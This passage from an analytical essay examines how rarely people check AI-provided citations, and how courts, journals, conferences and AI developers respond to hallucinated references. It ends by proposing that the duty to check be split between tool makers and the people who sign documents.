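Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to have it recorded in March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the page that cites sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

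The share of citations opened was probably well below 1 percent, because 88 percent of the summaries cited at least three sources. If each person who clicked opened one source out of three, readers opened about one citation in 300 overall. The count leaves out clicks on sources after the first three, and the researchers collected the summaries in April, by which time some may have changed. Neither problem is likely to hide much checking.

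*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports a later analysis of the same data. The difference in clicks on ordinary results remained after controlling for the type of query and each person's habits. This was not an experiment, so it can't show that the summaries caused people to click less.

Chatbot users also seldom visit other sites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. Almost three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no such visit recorded in those ten months. The 5.4 percent is low partly because many sessions involved no web search and so offered no sources to open.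 However, some of the visits were probably to shop or use an online tool, not to check a claim.

People check more references when asked to judge an answer, but still not many. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. Their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The study is too small to rank the systems.

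Citations also make people trust an answer more, even when the sources have nothing to do with it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations and others saw one or five, which were either relevant web pages or pages taken at random from other participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations did not increase trust more than one did.

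Participants checked the citations of only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8 percent), and checking meant only hovering over a number to see the web address. When they checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance). Seeing the address was apparently enough to remove the trust advantage of having citations.

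Participants trusted random citations less overall than relevant ones, which is puzzling because the two looked identical to anyone who didn't check. Perhaps some participants checked an early answer, saw an irrelevant address, and trusted the remaining answers less.

These studies used systems from 2024 and 2025, and better citations may have changed people's habits since. But more reliable citations give readers less reason to check, so c may well fall as the error rate does.

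### What courts require of the person who signs

Courts and publishers mostly make whoever submits a document responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. According to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025), at least 300 judges have added orders or local rules about AI. Some require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and others also require them to certify that they verified every citation.

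National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that disclosure rules have failed. Its main evidence is that American courts and opposing lawyers caught more than 1,500 AI hallucinations in three years, over 650 of them in 2026. This is weak evidence, because AI use grew over the same period and the article does not compare courts with and without disclosure rules.

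A lawyer who files unchecked citations is already breaking Rule 11, so requiring a second certificate about AI use adds little deterrence. Disclosing AI use could still help a judge decide which filings to check first, but only if few lawyers use AI. If a third or more of filings involve it, as the estimate for complaints in Santa Clara County suggests, disclosure will not narrow the search much.

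Florida has replaced AI disclosure rules with a general duty to cite accurately. In an order of 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The amendment took effect on 15 June and applies equally to lawyers and people representing themselves. A court may impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. A companion order, described in Jones Day's *Supreme Court of Florida Creates Statewide Standard for Artificial Intelligence Certification*, overrode the AI disclosure rules of Florida's circuit courts.

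The new wording applies whether or not the signer used AI, so nobody has to prove that a chatbot invented a case. Signers promise that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but their promise about citations has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, even an honest mistake breaks that promise, though judges can choose not to punish it. The order does not define "accurately cited", so it is unclear whether the term covers a real case that does not support the argument.

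The Florida rule gives signers a reason to check citations, but it doesn't make checking easier for the court. Two proposals from the National Law Review articles are meant to do both.

The first, called the Hyperlink Rule, would require a working link from every cited decision, statute or regulation to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer trying to link to an invented case should discover that it does not exist, and a judge could open each source with one click. New York's commercial courts set a partial precedent in 2020, when they began requiring links to documents in their own electronic files and letting judges require links to legal authorities too.

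An invented case name can still carry a link, although the National Law Review article claims that nobody can link to an invented case. Westlaw and Lexis have both linked invented case names to real decisions, and a lawyer could do the same. If software inserts the links, the lawyer may never open them. The model rule also accepts links that only the court can open, which would not help an opponent without a subscription. Links also do not stop lawyers from misdescribing real cases, as the article concedes.

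The other proposal is to file a copy of every cited case. The court's electronic filing system would match the copies against the list of citations and reject the filing if any copy were missing. This would give the judge the full text, which software could also search for quotations and page numbers.

When the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* asked for copies of the cited cases, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had made up. This contradicts the National Law Review article's assumption that nobody can produce a copy of a case that does not exist. The filing system would therefore have to compare each copy with an independent database, and if it can do that, it can look up most citations without the copies.

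Some judges also expect the other side to check. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated quotations but declined to award the opponents their legal fees, noting that they had not alerted the court to the fabrications. Opponents have a strong motive to check because exposing an invented case may help them win. But their clients pay for the work, and when the opponent has no lawyer or does not respond, the judge has to check.

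### Bans, rejections and screening in publishing

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, wrote on X that the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to 404 Media. His examples included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to make changes. After the ban, arXiv accepts an author's papers only if they have passed peer review elsewhere. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

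The announcement of the ban, quoted by FlowingData (2026), cites arXiv's code of conduct, which already made every author fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they were generated. ScienceAlert objects that banning dozens or hundreds of co-authors for one person's invented reference seems harsh, since specialists have to trust each other's parts of a paper. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that for teams of thousands, arXiv would leave the main sanction to the collaboration.

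Enforcement may be the weaker point. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research integrity specialist Reese Richardson points out that thousands of arXiv papers a year may contain invented references. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals, but if they pursued only a few, authors would have little to fear. If arXiv caught one offender in 50, the expected penalty would be about a week's ban, plus a small chance of the peer review requirement. Careful authors would still take the ban seriously, but they already check their references.

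ArXiv's staff and volunteers were already overloaded. Avasthi (2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions and almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026, and then limited each submitter to two papers a month. Gault (2026) also attributes the limit to moderators who could not keep up. The limit reduces the number of papers to check, but it applies equally to authors who check their references and those who don't.

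Conferences can check every submission because they have a deadline and a fixed set of papers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, worked with the company GPTZero to screen submissions for its 2026 conference. The software screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 in about 1,000 manuscripts, Naddaf and Quill report. Area chairs looked at the flagged references and the programme chairs checked them again, according to Meiklejohn, who was most struck by how much work the chairs described. At five minutes per flag, one round of checks would take 750 hours.

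The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference but did not say how many there were. ICLR (2026) reports 779 rejections without review, for procedural and content violations of all kinds. Even if all 779 papers had contained an invented reference, roughly a fifth of the flagged manuscripts would not have been rejected for one. Their authors may have withdrawn some of them, but many flags were probably false.

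Other conferences have acted later or less strictly. The ACL rejected papers it had already accepted for 2026 when its final checks found invented references in them. At NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, an outside analysis found invented references in at least 53 accepted papers from 2025. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes the resulting debate over whether to retract such papers or let their authors correct them. Allowing a correction fixes the reference, but an author who is caught then loses almost nothing.

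Journal publishers also differ in how they handle faulty references. Naddaf and Quill found that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Frontiers screens manuscripts at submission and finds possible reference problems in about 5 percent of them, though not all of these problems are real. Topaz and colleagues recommend automated checks before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

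Screening at submission means that c no longer depends on anyone's curiosity, and for invented references it can approach 100 percent. But none of these programmes systematically checks whether the sources support the claims, so c may be as low as before for that more common type of error.

### What AI developers promise

These court and publishing rules do not bind the company whose system wrote the citation, but some developers make promises voluntarily. Tay reports that the company behind Consensus, an academic search tool, says the tool can misread a source but cannot invent one, and that the makers of several similar tools claim much the same. Their software typically labels the retrieved papers, as Guan's design does, and rejects any draft containing a label that does not match.

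Tay tested this on 100 references, half from Consensus and half from a similar tool called Undermind. A checking service flagged seven as especially suspicious, but all seven were real works with incomplete or slightly wrong details. None of the 100 references was invented, though the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 3 percent. The promise seems broadly sound, but it covers only whether the source exists.

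The tests of products sold as nearly free of hallucinations showed that makers of legal research tools had promised more than they delivered. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers must answer for what they sign but argues that companies should not let their marketing outweigh their warnings. In many of the 114 American cases she examined, the lawyer had not understood that the tool could invent things.

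Legal requirements are minimal. Shi and colleagues note that in August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest services to assess and reduce risks to society and to undergo independent audits, but it sets no standard for citations. A regulator could treat unreliable citations as a risk to society.

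### Should the signer or the tool maker bear the burden?

The argument for holding the signer of a brief or paper responsible is that only the signer knows exactly what each citation is meant to prove and can weaken the claim if the source falls short. An AI developer does not see how the signer edits an answer before filing it. The signer's duty also covers errors people make without AI, and courts and journals can enforce it because they know who signed.

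If developers were liable for every bad citation, they might make their tools refuse difficult questions or raise prices, which would most hurt people who depend on free tools.

One argument for moving the burden of checking from users to developers is that it takes less work overall. A developer can write software once that confirms, for every user, that each cited source exists. If the duty falls on users, millions of them must repeat the same lookup, and most will not. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5 percent said they copied and pasted reference data without checking it. Threatening researchers with bans may change this, but a tool that checks by default would not rely on their diligence.

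It therefore seems sensible to divide the duty to check citations by type of error. Developers of tools that offer citations should have to ensure that the sources exist and that each reference matches what the system retrieved. The person who signs a document should remain responsible for whether the sources support its claims. This would not excuse a lawyer who files an invented case, since people can still take a reference from an old model or alter a good one.

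A registry or court filing system could catch what gets past both by looking up each citation on submission and warning the filer before anyone else sees the document. It should warn rather than reject, since no catalogue is complete.

A free citation check in the filing system would matter most to people without lawyers, who account for about 59 percent of the American entries in Charlotin's database. The Hyperlink Rule would exempt them unless a judge ordered otherwise, so it would miss most of these known cases. Florida includes them, although many cannot open the databases they would need and could lose their case over a chatbot's mistake. With a free check, courts would not have to choose between exempting these people and requiring checks that many of them cannot do. Small law firms would also benefit. Solo lawyers and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90 percent of the firms in Pfefferkorn's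 sample, but such firms are also very common, so this does not show that they are more careless.

Small journals face a similar problem. Suppose an editor receives 100 manuscripts a month with 40 references each, and uses a free tool that wrongly flags 5 percent of good references. The editor would have to clear about 200 false alarms a month, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. A large publisher can hire someone to do that, but a volunteer editor probably can't. If the tool sent its flags to the authors first, they could correct or explain most of them before the editor saw the paper.

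Authors also need protection from false accusations. Those who cite works that the big databases cover poorly, such as articles in regional journals, will probably have to defend themselves more often.

Someone accused of inventing a reference can usually settle the matter by sending a copy of the cited page, which an editor can check against a library's copy. Journals and arXiv should ask for that copy before they impose a penalty. By contrast, an author accused of submitting AI-written text may find it very hard to prove who wrote a sentence. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS used a detector of AI-written text to reject 178 submissions, and said it might reject another 123 unless their authors provided evidence of substantial human work.
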